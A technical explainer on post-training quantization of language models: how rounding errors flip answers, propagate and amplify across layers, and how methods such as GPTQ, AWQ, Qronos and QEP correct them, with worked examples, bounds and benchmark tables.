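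GPTQ had an advantage in these tests because Liu and colleagues calibrated it on the models' own mathematical reasoning. Its good scores therefore show how well it can do when the calibration text resembles the later prompts. AWQ used the Pile, a general text collection, for calibration and still lost only 1.6 points on QwQ-32B.

Liu and colleagues also found larger losses on harder problems. With 4 bits for weights, activations and cache, the best method lowered a 32B model's score by 4.2 points on AIME competition problems and 1.4 points on MATH-500, but did not lower it on GSM8K. The AIME set has 120 problems, so 4.2 points is five problems. A single score near 60% on a set that size has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so this comparison alone can't establish the pattern. In a separate analysis of MATH-500 by difficulty level, losses also tended to be larger on harder problems.

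The length of the calibration text can matter as well as its subject. FlatQuant, another method in the study, learns a transformation that spreads out large activations before rounding. When Liu and colleagues lengthened its calibration segments from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, the average score of the 1.5B model rose from 32.5% to 43.0%, again with 4 bits for everything. Some of this model's key features are extremely large, and its position encoding rotates pairs of features by an angle that depends on the token's position. The large values therefore appear in different features at later positions than in a short sample.

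### Answer flips

A quantized model can match the original's accuracy while giving different answers. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues compared quantized models, mostly from the Llama 2 and Yi families, with their originals answer by answer. They counted a flip whenever an answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Across seven benchmarks, six quantization methods kept accuracy within about two points of the original, yet up to 13.6% of the answers flipped. Only GPTQ with 8-bit weights produced a negligible number of flips.

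The flips largely cancel because wrong answers change more often than right ones. On MMLU, quantizing the 13B Llama 2 chat model to 4 bits with GPTQ changed 6.1% of its right answers and 14.4% of its wrong ones. If such a model started with 500 right answers out of 1,000, about 31 of them would become wrong, and 72 wrong answers would change. If 40% of those 72 changed to the right option, 29 would become right. Accuracy would fall from 50.0% to 49.8%, although 6% of the answers had flipped between right and wrong.

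Wrong answers change more often because the model's top two options are usually closer in probability, so a small change in the logits can swap them. Dutta and colleagues measured this gap for the 70B Llama 2 chat model on MMLU. It averaged 0.76 when the answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong.

Perplexity hides changes in a similar way. Suppose quantization raises the log-probability of one token by 0.5 and lowers that of another by 0.5. The average, and therefore the perplexity, is unchanged, but both probabilities have changed by a factor of about 1.65. Dutta and colleagues found that the changes on WikiText-2 looked much like symmetric noise, and recommend reporting the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) from the original model alongside perplexity.

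Counting flips detects changes that accuracy misses, but it only estimates the flip rate for the kind of prompt tested. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen prompts produces a flip, the true rate for that kind of prompt could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence). The test gives no limit on the rate for other kinds of prompts.

### When the generated texts diverge

Flips also occur within a text, whenever the original and altered models have different most likely next tokens. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, counted these flips in 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 open models. Each altered copy read the same text as its original, a procedure called teacher forcing, and Felicio recorded at each position whether their most likely next tokens differed.

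The share of positions where the two models' top tokens differed was close to the total variation between their predictions. Total variation here is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities for each possible token, averaged over positions. The median ratio of the share of differing top tokens to the total variation was 1.05, so a total variation of 0.03 typically means that about 3% of the top tokens change.

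KL is harder to interpret. When quantization changes the logits by a small amount ε, the gap between the top two tokens changes in proportion to ε, but KL changes in proportion to ε². The number of flips (positions where the top token changes) therefore grows roughly with the square root of KL, so cutting KL to a quarter only about halves the flips. The conversion also depends on the model and the text. With the factors Felicio measured, a KL of 0.01 means the top token changes at 1.3% to 5.7% of positions.

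In ordinary use, each token a model generates becomes part of its input. Once the quantized model generates a different token from the original model, the two continue from different texts. Their layers' inputs then differ by more than rounding error, so a limit on the error for a shared input no longer applies. If the top token changed independently at 1% of positions, the two models would generate the same first 100 tokens with a probability of 37% and the same first 500 with a probability of 0.7%. These figures are only a rough guide, because real changes concentrate at positions where the original model's top tokens had nearly equal probabilities.

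A different token may be a harmless synonym or may change the result. Both can happen at many points in a GSM8K solution. Dutta and colleagues found that 12% to 30% of GSM8K answers flipped with two common 8-bit and 4-bit methods. On TriviaQA, which asks for short facts, only 2% to 4% flipped.

In an example from Liu and colleagues, a problem gives three points in space and asks for an angle, which is 120 degrees. A 32B model with 4-bit weights and activations used −1 for a coordinate that should have been −2. The rest of its calculations were correct given that coordinate, but the error changed its answer to 126 degrees. Token selection in this test is partly random, so a single example cannot prove that quantization caused the error.

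Errors during generation can also trap a model in a loop. Sukthanker and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B-A3B on 262 of the harder MATH-500 problems. Quantization to 2 bits lowered its accuracy from 72.1% to 40.5% and made it repeat itself more often. When they reduced the probability of tokens that had already appeared, accuracy rose to 63.4% for the 2-bit model and 77.1% for the original, narrowing the gap from 31.6 points to 13.7 without any change to the quantized weights.

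## How errors pass from layer to layer

For each token, a Llama-2-type model with 32 blocks multiplies by 224 weight matrices before it computes the logits. If the developer has quantized them all, only the query, key and value matrices of the first block receive exact inputs. Every later matrix receives an input that earlier rounding has changed.

Let W be a layer's weight matrix and Q its quantized version. With X for the exact inputs and X̃ for those the layer actually receives, the earlier identity for a single neuron becomes

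XW − X̃Q = (X − X̃)W + X̃(W − Q).

The term (X − X̃)W is the propagated error from earlier layers, and X̃(W − Q) is the layer's own rounding error on the input it receives. The total also equals X(W − Q) + (X − X̃)Q, where X(W − Q) is the local error, the layer's rounding error on an exact input. The two rounding errors differ by (X − X̃)(W − Q), the product of the input error and the weight error, which is small if both are small.

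For example, suppose a layer has a single weight of 0.7, which the quantizer rounds to 0.6, and errors in earlier layers have changed its input from 2 to 2.2. The exact output is 1.40 and the quantized output is 1.32. The propagated error is −0.2 × 0.7 = −0.14, and the layer's own error is 2.2 × 0.1 = 0.22. These partly cancel, leaving a total error of 0.08. On the exact input, the layer's own error would have been 0.20.

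A guarantee stated for X limits X(W − Q), but X̃(W − Q) can be much larger. In the earlier example with four weights of ½, the rounding (1, 1, 0, 0) is exact on the calibration input (1, 1, 1, 1). If errors in earlier layers change this input to (1.1, 1, 0.9, 1), the same rounding has an error of 0.1. The guarantee can therefore fail even for a prompt that appeared word for word in the calibration text.

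GPTQ avoids this problem by calibrating on X̃, while AWQ calibrates on X. Arai and Ichikawa (2025) note in *Quantization Error Propagation* that there is no consensus about which works better. Calibrating on X̃ still leaves the propagated error out of the objective, and a new prompt produces a new X̃. Some recent theory also leaves out the propagated error. *Scale Sensitivity in Low-Bit Post-Training Quantization* (von Berg, Datres and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how the reconstruction error depends on the grid step. The inputs can come from exact or quantized earlier layers, but the analysis holds them fixed.

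### A bound over many blocks

*Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* derives a bound on the total error after L blocks. Let S_ℓ be the residual stream after block ℓ of the original model, with the vectors of all tokens in one matrix, and let S̃_ℓ be the stream in the quantized model. Write f_ℓ for everything that block ℓ adds to the stream, and f̃_ℓ for the quantized version:

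S_ℓ = S_{ℓ−1} + f_ℓ(S_{ℓ−1}) and S̃_ℓ = S̃_{ℓ−1} + f̃_ℓ(S̃_{ℓ−1}).

The bound needs two numbers for each block. One is a limit ε_ℓ on the local error, the length of f̃_ℓ(S_{ℓ−1}) − f_ℓ(S_{ℓ−1}). The other is K_ℓ, the Lipschitz constant of the quantized block f̃_ℓ. It is the largest factor by which f̃_ℓ can enlarge the distance between two inputs. If E_ℓ is the length of S̃_ℓ − S_ℓ, the proof takes four steps:

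1. Subtract the two equations, then add and subtract f̃_ℓ(S_{ℓ−1}). The new error is the old error S̃_{ℓ−1} − S_{ℓ−1}, plus f̃_ℓ(S̃_{ℓ−1}) − f̃_ℓ(S_{ℓ−1}), plus the local error.
2. The middle term compares the same block on two inputs that are E_{ℓ−1} apart, so its length is at most K_ℓ·E_{ℓ−1}.
3. By the triangle inequality, E_ℓ ≤ (1 + K_ℓ)·E_{ℓ−1} + ε_ℓ.
4. The stream starts out exact, so E_0 = 0. Applying step 3 to each block in turn gives the bound.

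E_L ≤ Σ_ℓ ε_ℓ·Π_{m>ℓ} (1 + K_m)

Each local error enters the stream once, and every later block can multiply it by up to 1 + K_m. The 1 comes from the residual connection, which passes the old error on unchanged. The table shows the bound for 32 blocks with equal local errors ε and equal constants K.

| K in every block | Bound on the total error | Share from the first block |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32ε | 1ε |
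| 0.1 | 201ε | 19ε |
| 0.5 | 863,000ε | 288,000ε |
| 1 | 4.3 billion ε | 2.1 billion ε |

Depth matters as much as K. With K = 0.1 and 80 blocks, the bound is about 20,500ε. Constants inside a block also combine. If the attention part has constant K_A and the feed-forward part has constant K_F, the factor for the whole block is (1 + K_A)(1 + K_F), so two constants of 0.05 give K ≈ 0.1.

The local errors in this theorem are defined on exact inputs. For a method that calibrates on X̃, one can instead add and subtract f_ℓ(S̃_{ℓ−1}) in the first step. Then ε_ℓ becomes the block's error on the input it receives, and K_ℓ becomes the constant of the original block. In both versions, ε_ℓ depends on the prompt, so a value measured on calibration text holds only for that text. The paper's experiments simulate single layers and do not test the depth bound.

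### Why typical errors are much smaller

If no block enlarges the errors, the triangle inequality bounds the total of the 32 local errors by 32ε, which covers the case where they all point in the same direction. If the errors are also independent with mean zero, their squared lengths add up on average, and the typical total is √32·ε, or about 5.7ε.

Partly aligned errors give a total between these two cases. Suppose every block's error contains the same vector of length 0.3ε, and the rest is independent from block to block. The shared part accounts for only 9% of each error's squared length, but it adds up to 9.6ε over 32 blocks and raises the typical total to about 11ε. *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) makes the same distinction between errors whose variances add and a systematic bias that builds up with depth.

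Lipschitz constants are also worst-case figures, because they describe the direction that a block stretches most. Suppose the stream has 4,096 features, and each block doubles the error along one direction while leaving all others unchanged. Then K = 1, and the bound allows the first block's error to grow 2.1 billion-fold over the 31 later blocks. For an error in a random direction, the actual growth depends on which directions the blocks double:

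- If they double 31 perpendicular directions, the root-mean-square length of the error grows by about 1%.
- If they all double the same direction, it grows about 34 million-fold.

The constants K are identical in both cases. A realistic estimate must therefore account for how the stretched directions of different blocks line up, which the product of the (1 + K_m) does not include. Blocks can also shrink an error, and the bound does not include this effect either.

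### Softmax and attention

How much a block enlarges an error depends on its parts and on the input. If a token attends to two keys with equal scores, each key has a weight of 0.50, and an error of 0.4 in the difference between the scores raises one weight to 0.60. If the scores differ by 6, the larger weight is 0.9975, and an error that reduces the difference by 0.4 lowers that weight only to 0.9963. A weight p changes at a rate of p(1 − p) as the difference changes, which is 0.25 for equal scores and about 0.0025 for a difference of 6.

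The smaller weight still changes a lot in relative terms, from 0.0025 to 0.0037. This matters if the corresponding value vector is very long.

Programs that compute softmax usually subtract the largest score from all the scores first, to keep the exponentials from overflowing. Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* that this step at most quadruples the calculation's sensitivity to small errors. When most of the attention goes to a few tokens, their bound on the rounding error depends on an effective number of tokens instead of the full length of the text.

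The scores themselves can have large errors because each is a product of a query and a key. An error Δq in the query changes the score by Δq·k divided by a constant, so a key with a larger norm gives a larger error. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in 2021 that dot-product attention therefore has no single Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs.

A one-dimensional example shows why. Let each token's query, key and value all equal its input, and let the inputs of three tokens be r, −r and 0. The last token's query is 0, so all its scores are 0, and its output is the average of the three values, which is also 0. If a small error changes its input from 0 to x, its attention shifts towards the other token whose input has the same sign as x. To first order, its output becomes x·(2r² + 1)/3. For r = 1, the output error is as large as the input error. For r = 10, it is 67 times as large,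 and for r = 100, about 6,700 times.

In current models, normalization limits the length of the vectors that enter attention, and on a bounded set of inputs a finite constant does exist. Let p_j be the attention weights, s_j the scores, v_j the values, and a = Σ_j p_j·v_j the output of one head for one token. For small errors,

Δa ≈ Σ_j p_j·Δv_j + Σ_j p_j·Δs_j·(v_j − a).

The length of the first sum is at most the largest error in any value. The length of the second is at most the largest score error times the p_j-weighted average distance between the values and their mean a. If all the values are nearly equal, even a large score error has little effect, because it only moves weight between similar vectors.

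This limit on the error in a single token's output does not depend on the number of tokens, but the error of the whole matrix can. Suppose 10,000 tokens all give nearly all their attention to the first token. An error in that token's value then reaches all 10,000 outputs. No single output has a larger error than the value did, but the length of the matrix error is about 100 times that of the original error.

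Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024) derived bounds on the local Lipschitz constant, which limits how much attention can enlarge small errors near a given input. One of them, the mean-field bound, treats the tokens as a continuous distribution. Budzinskiy and colleagues improved on it for ordinary sequences, with bounds that do not depend on the length of the text, and obtained an even lower bound for inputs that contain a massive outlier.

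### Normalization and the feed-forward part

RMSNorm, the normalization in most current models, can enlarge or shrink an error when it divides a token's vector by the root mean square of its entries. Dividing by a root mean square of 0.1 makes an error perpendicular to the vector 10 times larger, and dividing by 10 shrinks it to a tenth. An error along the vector mostly disappears, because it changes only the vector's length, which the division resets to a fixed value.

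RMSNorm does not increase the relative size of small errors if all its learned factors are equal. If they differ, the relative error grows by a factor of at most ‖g‖_∞·‖x‖/‖g⊙x‖, according to Budzinskiy and colleagues, where g is the vector of learned factors, ‖g‖_∞ is the largest of their absolute values, and g⊙x is the entry-by-entry product.

If x = (10, 1) and the learned factor is g = (0.1, 1), an error of 0.1 in the second feature is about 1% of the length of x. Multiplying by g reduces the first feature to 1 but leaves the error at 0.1, so the result is (1, 1.1) instead of (1, 1), a relative error of about 7%.

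An older method, LayerNorm, subtracts the average entry before dividing, which can make an error much larger relative to what remains. For example, the vector (100, 101, 102) becomes (−1, 0, 1) before the division. An error of 0.5 in the middle entry is 0.3% of the original vector's length, but it changes the normalized vector by about 28%. An error that shifts all entries equally, however, disappears. Budzinskiy and colleagues conclude that neither LayerNorm nor RMSNorm is always less sensitive to errors. They also prove that calculating RMSNorm in floating-point arithmetic adds only a small relative error, whereas when a few entries are very large, LayerNorm's error depends on the size of the others.

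The feed-forward part multiplies its up and gate results, so the same errors in them change the product more when the results are larger. If the values are 3 and 4 and each is 0.1 too high, their product is 12.71 instead of 12. If the values are 30 and 40, the same errors give 1,207.01 instead of 1,200. The second error is about ten times as large, but much smaller relative to the product. This calculation leaves out the nonlinear function on the gate, which barely changes large positive values.

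Normalization also makes K smaller in later blocks if the residual stream gets longer. Each block divides its copy of the stream by the stream's size, so the same absolute error has less effect on what the block adds when the stream is longer. If the stream lengthens steadily, so that K_m = 1/m in block m, the depth bound for 32 blocks is about 102ε, compared with 4.3 billion ε when K = 1 in every block.

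Budzinskiy and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a worst-case bound for the whole transformer. The bound depends on both the size of the weights and how the stream grows. Halving the attention output and down matrices in every block halves both what each block adds to the stream and the error it adds. If the blocks' total contribution to the stream also halves, the bound on the relative error does not change. Experiments with GPT-2 supported this, except where rescaling qualitatively changed how the stream grew.

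The analysis assumes that quantization rounds every entry with a small relative error. Rounding to a uniform grid violates this assumption for entries near zero. In the first 3-bit example, the weight 0.08 became 0, a relative error of 100%. The bound would therefore need to change before it could cover methods such as GPTQ, which may also move a weight by several grid steps.

### Large activations

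Very large activations magnify weight errors. A weight error of 0.01 contributes 0.01 to the output error when the weight multiplies an activation of 1, and 5 when it multiplies an activation of 500. If the developer also quantizes the activations, the very large ones make the quantization grid coarser for the others.

Kaliaperumal measured the effect of this coarser grid in BERT-base, a 110-million-parameter model that he had trained to judge whether a sentence answers a question. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time. He set each activation range in advance and used one step size for all the features of a layer's input.

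| Quantization | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 89.66% |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 54.33% |
| The same, with the range cut at the 99.9th percentile | 50.54% |
| Separate steps for 2 groups of features | 49.46% |
| Separate steps for 3 groups | 66.12% |
| Separate steps for 4 groups | 86.18% |
| Selected parts kept at 16 bits | 89.42% |

The selected parts were the output matrices of the attention and feed-forward blocks and the inputs to the residual additions. Keeping these at 16 bits restored almost all of the accuracy, so most of the damage came from rounding close to the residual stream. Clipping the largest activations made the grid finer for the rest but did not help. Kaliaperumal infers that the large values contain information the model needs.

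In the original model, large values became more dominant with depth. The largest 1% of features held 15% of the total squared activation at the embedding and 55% in layer 11, while the average variance per feature rose from 0.25 to 0.58. Later layers therefore had inputs that were harder to round, even without error from earlier layers. These figures come from 64 text samples and one training run on one task, and Kaliaperumal warns against applying them to models with billions of parameters. Methods such as QuaRot also avoid the coarsest part of this setup.

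Large values cause errors in floating-point numbers too, because rounding error grows with the size of the number, as *Induced Numerical Instability* (2026) notes. BF16, a common 16-bit format, keeps seven binary digits after the leading one. Between 512 and 1,024, its neighbouring values are 4 apart, so 1,000 plus 1 rounds back to 1,000. The same paper looks for inputs that maximize a model's numerical error. Estimates based on typical text do not cover such inputs.

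If the residual stream itself is rounded to a coarse grid, small additions can disappear. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives an example in which a number starts at 0 and should reach 1 after D steps that each add 1/D. With a grid step of 0.1 and 32 steps, each addition is about 0.03, which is less than half a grid step. If the computer rounds after each addition, the number returns to 0 every time.

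More depth can make a quantized model less accurate. In Soltanalian's setting, the model approximates a fixed calculation with D small steps. The approximation error falls in proportion to 1/D, but rounding the whole residual stream at each step adds an error that can grow in proportion to D. Storing the rounding remainder and including it in the next addition prevents this growth. Weight-only methods avoid the problem more simply by keeping the stream in 16 bits or more.

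### Measurements in real models

Arai and Ichikawa measured how quantization error grows in Llama-2-7B by quantizing the first 10 blocks with round-to-nearest and leaving the later blocks unquantized. After each block, they computed the squared difference between this model's stream and the original model's on calibration text. The difference grew roughly exponentially across the 10 quantized blocks and kept growing in the unquantized ones.

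The later growth, in the exact blocks, is clearer evidence of amplification because those blocks add no rounding error of their own. Growth in the quantized blocks could also come from each block adding new error. If each block added the same error vector and none amplified it, the squared difference after 10 blocks would be 100 times the squared difference after one.

This measurement is of absolute error in one model. The relative error would grow more slowly, and might not grow at all, if the norm of the residual stream also grew. A sum over all tokens can also depend heavily on a few tokens with very large activations.

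Arai and Ichikawa use a proof to explain the exponential growth. For a chain of layers without residual connections, they derive an upper bound on the error that contains the product of γ_l·‖W_l‖ over all layers, where γ_l is the Lipschitz constant of the layer's nonlinear function and ‖W_l‖ is the largest factor by which the layer's matrix can stretch a vector. If every γ_l·‖W_l‖ exceeds 1 by at least some fixed amount, the bound grows exponentially with depth, but the error itself may grow more slowly or not at all.

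The proof also omits every product of two weight errors. Arai and Ichikawa justify this for 8-bit rounding, where they put the relative error of the weights at 1% to 10%. The omitted terms matter more with fewer bits. For example, if the weights are normally distributed and come in groups of 128, with the step set by the largest weight in each group, the relative error is about 12% for 4-bit rounding and more than twice that for 3-bit rounding.

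Measurements of floating-point rounding are more favourable. *TTrace* (2025), which describes a tool for finding bugs in distributed training, reports that rounding errors in the activations and gradients of transformers in BF16 stayed close to the precision of the number format. Llama and Mamba, a model without attention, showed similar patterns. Text length and the number of attention heads did not affect the errors.

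BF16 rounding changes a number by at most about 0.4%. If each of 31 later blocks doubled an error of that size while the residual stream's norm stayed constant, the error would grow to more than 8 million times the size of the stream. Ordinary models are usable in BF16, so typical rounding errors must grow much more slowly.

The comparison with quantization is imperfect, because the 12% error of 4-bit weights is about 30 times the BF16 limit of 0.4%. A block may respond almost linearly to a change of 0.4% but not to one of 12%. Weight errors are also the same for every token, so they have more opportunity to build up in one direction than the rounding errors of individual calculations, which vary.

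### When the damage from each layer adds up

A model's total quality loss can still be close to a weighted sum of the errors in its layers. Malinovskii and colleagues (2025) proved a result of this kind, called the linearity theorem. Budzinskiy and colleagues describe it as a bound on expected perplexity in terms of the expected relative errors of the weights.

An expansion of the loss shows when such a sum is accurate. Let e_ℓ be the weight error in layer ℓ, with all its entries in one vector, and e the errors of all layers together. With g for the gradient of the average loss and H for its matrix of second derivatives, the change in loss is approximately

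g·e + ½·eᵀHe.

Three conditions reduce this to a sum over layers:

- The original weights are close to a minimum of the average loss, so that g is almost zero.
- The errors in different layers have mean zero and are independent, so the terms that combine two layers average out.
- The errors are small enough for the terms beyond the second order to be negligible.

The expected change is then the sum over layers of ½·E[e_ℓᵀH_ℓe_ℓ], where H_ℓ is the part of H for layer ℓ. If the error has no preferred direction within a layer, each term simplifies to a_ℓ·t_ℓ², where t_ℓ is the root-mean-square error relative to the size of the layer's weights and a_ℓ is a constant for the layer.

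Suppose quantizing one layer raises the loss by 0.02 and quantizing another raises it by 0.03. The formula predicts an increase of 0.05 for both together. Removing one bit per weight roughly doubles the error, which quadruples the predicted increase to about 0.20.

The formula allows for amplification between layers. Each a_ℓ includes the effect of later layers on an error from layer ℓ, so a layer whose errors grow on the way to the output has a large a_ℓ. The formula leaves out the interaction between errors from different layers. If all 32 layers contribute equal errors that affect the output in the same way, the squared total error is 32² = 1,024 times one layer's squared error, while the additive formula gives 32 times.

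GPTQ does not fully satisfy the second condition. It rounds later layers using inputs that already contain errors from earlier ones, so the errors are not independent. The errors also have preferred directions, because GPTQ moves them away from directions that are common in the calibration text. Random rounding or random rotations bring a method closer to meeting the assumptions.

The third condition fails when the weights are quantized too coarsely, as in the 3-bit round-to-nearest version of Llama-3.1-8B. The additive formula is therefore most useful for comparing layers when the total damage is small, for example to decide which should get an extra bit.

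The effect of a layer's error also depends on which tokens it occurs on. *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* approximates the change in loss by half the average of (g_t·Δy_t)² over the calibration tokens, where Δy_t is the change in the layer's output for token t and g_t is the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. In this approximation, an error perpendicular to g_t has no effect, however large, and a small error can matter if it occurs on a token with a large gradient.

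The paper builds on this with a version of GPTQ that weights each token by ‖g_t‖². In simulations of a 96-feature layer at 4 bits, this version's ordinary reconstruction error was 4.2 times that of GPTQ, but its estimated loss was 3.2 times lower. The result does not show that a real model would improve, because the data are artificial and the new version minimizes the same estimate used to compare the two.

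Chee and colleagues found that gradients for individual texts are much larger than the average gradient, so the first condition also usually fails for a single prompt. The term g·e can then be the largest part of the change. It is positive for some prompts and negative for others, so it mostly cancels in the average perplexity but remains in each prompt's error.

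## Quantization methods that correct errors from earlier layers

GPTQ calibrates each layer on X̃, the inputs that layer receives in the partly quantized model, and chooses quantized weights that closely reproduce X̃W, the output of the original weights W on those inputs. If rounding in earlier layers has already moved X̃W away from XW, the layer's output in the original model, GPTQ preserves that error. Several methods from 2025 use XW as the target instead, so that each layer can compensate for errors from the layers before it.

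### Three targets for one layer

| Output to match | Inputs used | Quantity to minimize | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| XW | X | ‖XW − XQ‖² | AWQ |
| X̃W | X̃ | ‖X̃W − X̃Q‖² | GPTQ |
| XW | X̃ | ‖XW − X̃Q‖² | Qronos, QEP, GPTAQ |

Suppose a layer has one weight, w = 1, and a quantization grid of multiples of 0.2. On two calibration tokens the original inputs are 2 and 1, but earlier rounding has changed the first to 2.5. The weight is already on the grid, so a quantized weight of q = 1 best meets both AWQ's and GPTQ's targets. The layer then outputs 2.5 and 1 instead of 2 and 1.

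The real-valued weight that best reproduces the original outputs from the received inputs is (2.5·2 + 1·1)/(2.5² + 1²), or about 0.83. Rounding it to the nearest grid value, 0.8, gives outputs of 2.0 and 0.8. The summed squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.04, although the second token, which had no error before, now has an error of 0.2.

A finer grid for this layer would not have helped GPTQ. Changing the grid affects only the layer's own rounding error, X̃(W − Q), not the propagated error, (X − X̃)W (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Qronos*). To reduce the propagated error, a quantization method has to move the layer's weights away from their original values.

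### How Qronos rounds a neuron

Qronos processes one neuron w at a time, like GPTQ:

1. Keep all the other weights at their original values, and choose the grid value for the first weight that brings the output on X̃ closest to Xw.
2. Adjust all the remaining weights by least squares, again to bring the output on X̃ closest to Xw.
3. Round the next weight to the nearest grid value.
4. Adjust the weights after it to compensate for this rounding, and return to step 3 until no weights remain.

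Steps 3 and 4 are the same as in GPTQ calibrated on X̃. Zhang and colleagues prove that these steps give the same result as comparing with Xw at every step. After step 2, the remaining error is perpendicular to the columns of all the later weights, so no change to those weights could reduce it. From then on, the algorithm only corrects for new rounding errors.

The earlier GPTQ example had two weights of 0.4, a grid of whole numbers, and the inputs (1, 1) and (1, 0). Suppose these are the received inputs and the original inputs were (2, 1) and (2, 0). The original outputs are then 1.2 and 0.8. GPTQ's targets are 0.8 and 0.4, the outputs of the unquantized weights on the received inputs. It therefore produces the same quantized weights as before, (0, 1), which give outputs of 1 and 0. The squared errors against the original outputs sum to 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68.

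In step 1, Qronos keeps the second weight at 0.4. The first weight then has to supply 0.8 on each token, so Qronos rounds it to 1. Step 2 lowers the second weight to 0.2, because the first output still lacks 0.2, and step 3 rounds it to 0. The outputs are 1 and 1, and the squared errors sum to 0.08.

Storing both X and X̃ for 128 passages of 2,048 tokens would take over 30 GB for Llama-3.1-8B. Qronos needs only the two square matrices X̃ᵀX̃ and X̃ᵀX, which a program can add up passage by passage, cutting peak memory by a factor of 18. Qronos must run the calibration text through both the original and the quantized model, so the whole procedure took 19.7% longer than with GPTQ for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights and 8.7% longer for one with 32 billion.

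### The bound for Qronos

In *Provable Post-Training Quantization*, Zhang and colleagues derived an exact formula for the error of Qronos on the calibration inputs. Let r_j be the error from rounding weight j, at most δ/2 in size on an infinite grid, and let X̃_j^⊥ be the part of column X̃_j perpendicular to all later columns. Then

Xw − X̃q = R + Σ_j r_j·X̃_j^⊥.

R is what remains of the propagated error Xw − X̃w after two projections. The first removes the error's component along X̃_1, and the second removes everything the later columns can reproduce. The corresponding formula for GPTQ contains the full error Xw − X̃w, with different values of r_j. In the two-weight example, the propagated error is (0.4, 0.4), a multiple of the first column, so R is zero.

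The formula gives the bound

‖Xw − X̃q‖ ≤ ‖R‖ + (δ/2)·‖X̃‖_F.

(This form includes a square root that the printed version omits from one term.) A second bound, for random rounding, limits the error in each output separately, as the GPTQ bound does. Both bounds cover one neuron on the calibration inputs and set λ to zero for simplicity. Both also contain R, so they can be computed only after running the earlier layers and measuring the error those layers left uncorrected.

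Projections never lengthen a vector, so ‖R‖ is at most the length of the propagated error. Zhang and colleagues expect it to be much smaller because the projections confine R to a subspace of much lower dimension. This reason is weak with the usual calibration set. For 262,144 tokens and 4,096 features, the projections remove at most 4,096 of the output vector's 262,144 dimensions, or 1.6%. If the propagated error had no relation to the received inputs, R would be almost as long as the error. Correction helps when a linear function of the received inputs predicts the propagated error well.

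They also write that R vanishes when X̃ has low rank and its columns are in general position. But in that case R is the part of the propagated error outside the span of the columns, and that part need not be zero. For example, if all of a token's received inputs are zero, no choice of weights can restore a nonzero output.

### The corrected weights in QEP

Quantization Error Propagation (QEP), the method of Arai and Ichikawa, separates the correction from the rounding. It first solves the problem without a grid, which gives the corrected weights

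W* = W + (X̃ᵀX̃)⁻¹X̃ᵀ(X − X̃)W.

The added term comes from a linear regression that predicts the propagated error (X − X̃)W from the received inputs X̃. QEP then passes W* to an ordinary quantization method, which approximates X̃W*. This problem has the usual form, so QEP works with round-to-nearest, GPTQ, AWQ and QuIP, which applies random rotations before rounding.

With GPTQ as the rounding method, this is nearly the same as Qronos. Zhang and colleagues mention the same combination as a variant of their algorithm. It leaves only the part of the propagated error outside the span of X̃'s columns, and that part is never longer than R.

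A strength α between 0 and 1 controls how much of the correction QEP applies:

W*(α) = W + α·(X̃ᵀX̃)⁻¹X̃ᵀ(X − X̃)W.

The method is the same as ordinary calibration on X̃ at α = 0 and applies the full correction at α = 1. In the first one-weight example, the corrected weight before rounding is 1 at α = 0, 0.91 at α = ½ and 0.83 at α = 1.

### What the QEP theorem compares

Arai and Ichikawa state a theorem that the output error of a network quantized with QEP is no larger than that of the same network quantized without it. They also state that the error decreases steadily as each α approaches 1. Both results concern the error on the given data X. The network is a chain of layers that each multiply by a matrix and apply a Lipschitz activation function, with no attention or residual stream.

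The theorem compares two errors but does not bound either one. Its result also depends on its conditions, as a chain of three one-weight layers shows. The input is 1, the grid step is 0.1, and the layers have no activation functions. Round-to-nearest quantizes each layer, with or without the full correction.

| Layer | Weight | Original output | Uncorrected weight and output | Corrected weight and output |
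|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 1.040 | 1.0, 1.000 | 1.0, 1.000 |
| 2 | 1.04 | 1.082 | 1.0, 1.000 | 1.1, 1.100 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 1.038 | 1.0, 1.000 | 0.9, 0.990 |

After the second layer, correction has reduced the error from 0.082 to 0.018. After the third, however, the error is 0.048 with correction and only 0.038 without it. In the uncorrected network, the third weight happened to round up, which offset part of the loss from the first two. The corrected network needed a third weight of 0.944, but the closest available values were 0.9 and 1.0.

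The proofs in the appendix exclude such cases by treating the two methods' rounding errors as the same. Arai and Ichikawa justify this by saying that any difference is at most a few percent. They also ignore all products of two weight errors. The theorem therefore describes the effect of correction when both methods have equal rounding errors, and correction can still make an individual network worse.

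### Perplexity and accuracy after correction

Arai and Ichikawa calibrated the correction on 128 passages from C4 and measured perplexity on text from a different source, WikiText-2. Each entry gives the perplexity without QEP, then with it. All the weights of a neuron shared one quantization step, instead of the usual one per group of 128 weights.

| Bits | Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B | Llama-3-8B |
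|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | GPTQ | 6.08 → 5.93 | 3.59 → 3.58 | 147.9 → 9.5 |
| 4 | QuIP | 8.43 → 5.75 | 3.83 → 3.49 | 7.00 → 6.65 |
| 3 | GPTQ | 10.88 → 7.90 | 4.86 → 4.10 | 64.5 → 18.8 |
| 3 | QuIP | 12.05 → 6.15 | 4.14 → 3.81 | 8.29 → 7.70 |
| 2 | GPTQ | 13,051 → 7,214 | 107.5 → 52.5 | 236,597 → 282,245 |
| 2 | QuIP | 65.6 → 12.0 | 6.54 → 5.87 | 70.5 → 27.3 |

Across four methods, five models, and bit widths of 4 and 3, QEP lowered the perplexity in all 40 combinations. At 2 bits, it raised the perplexity in seven of the 20 combinations, but those seven models were unusable with or without QEP, with perplexities above 1,300. QuIP was the only method that produced 2-bit versions of most of the models that worked at all, and QEP lowered the perplexity of all five.

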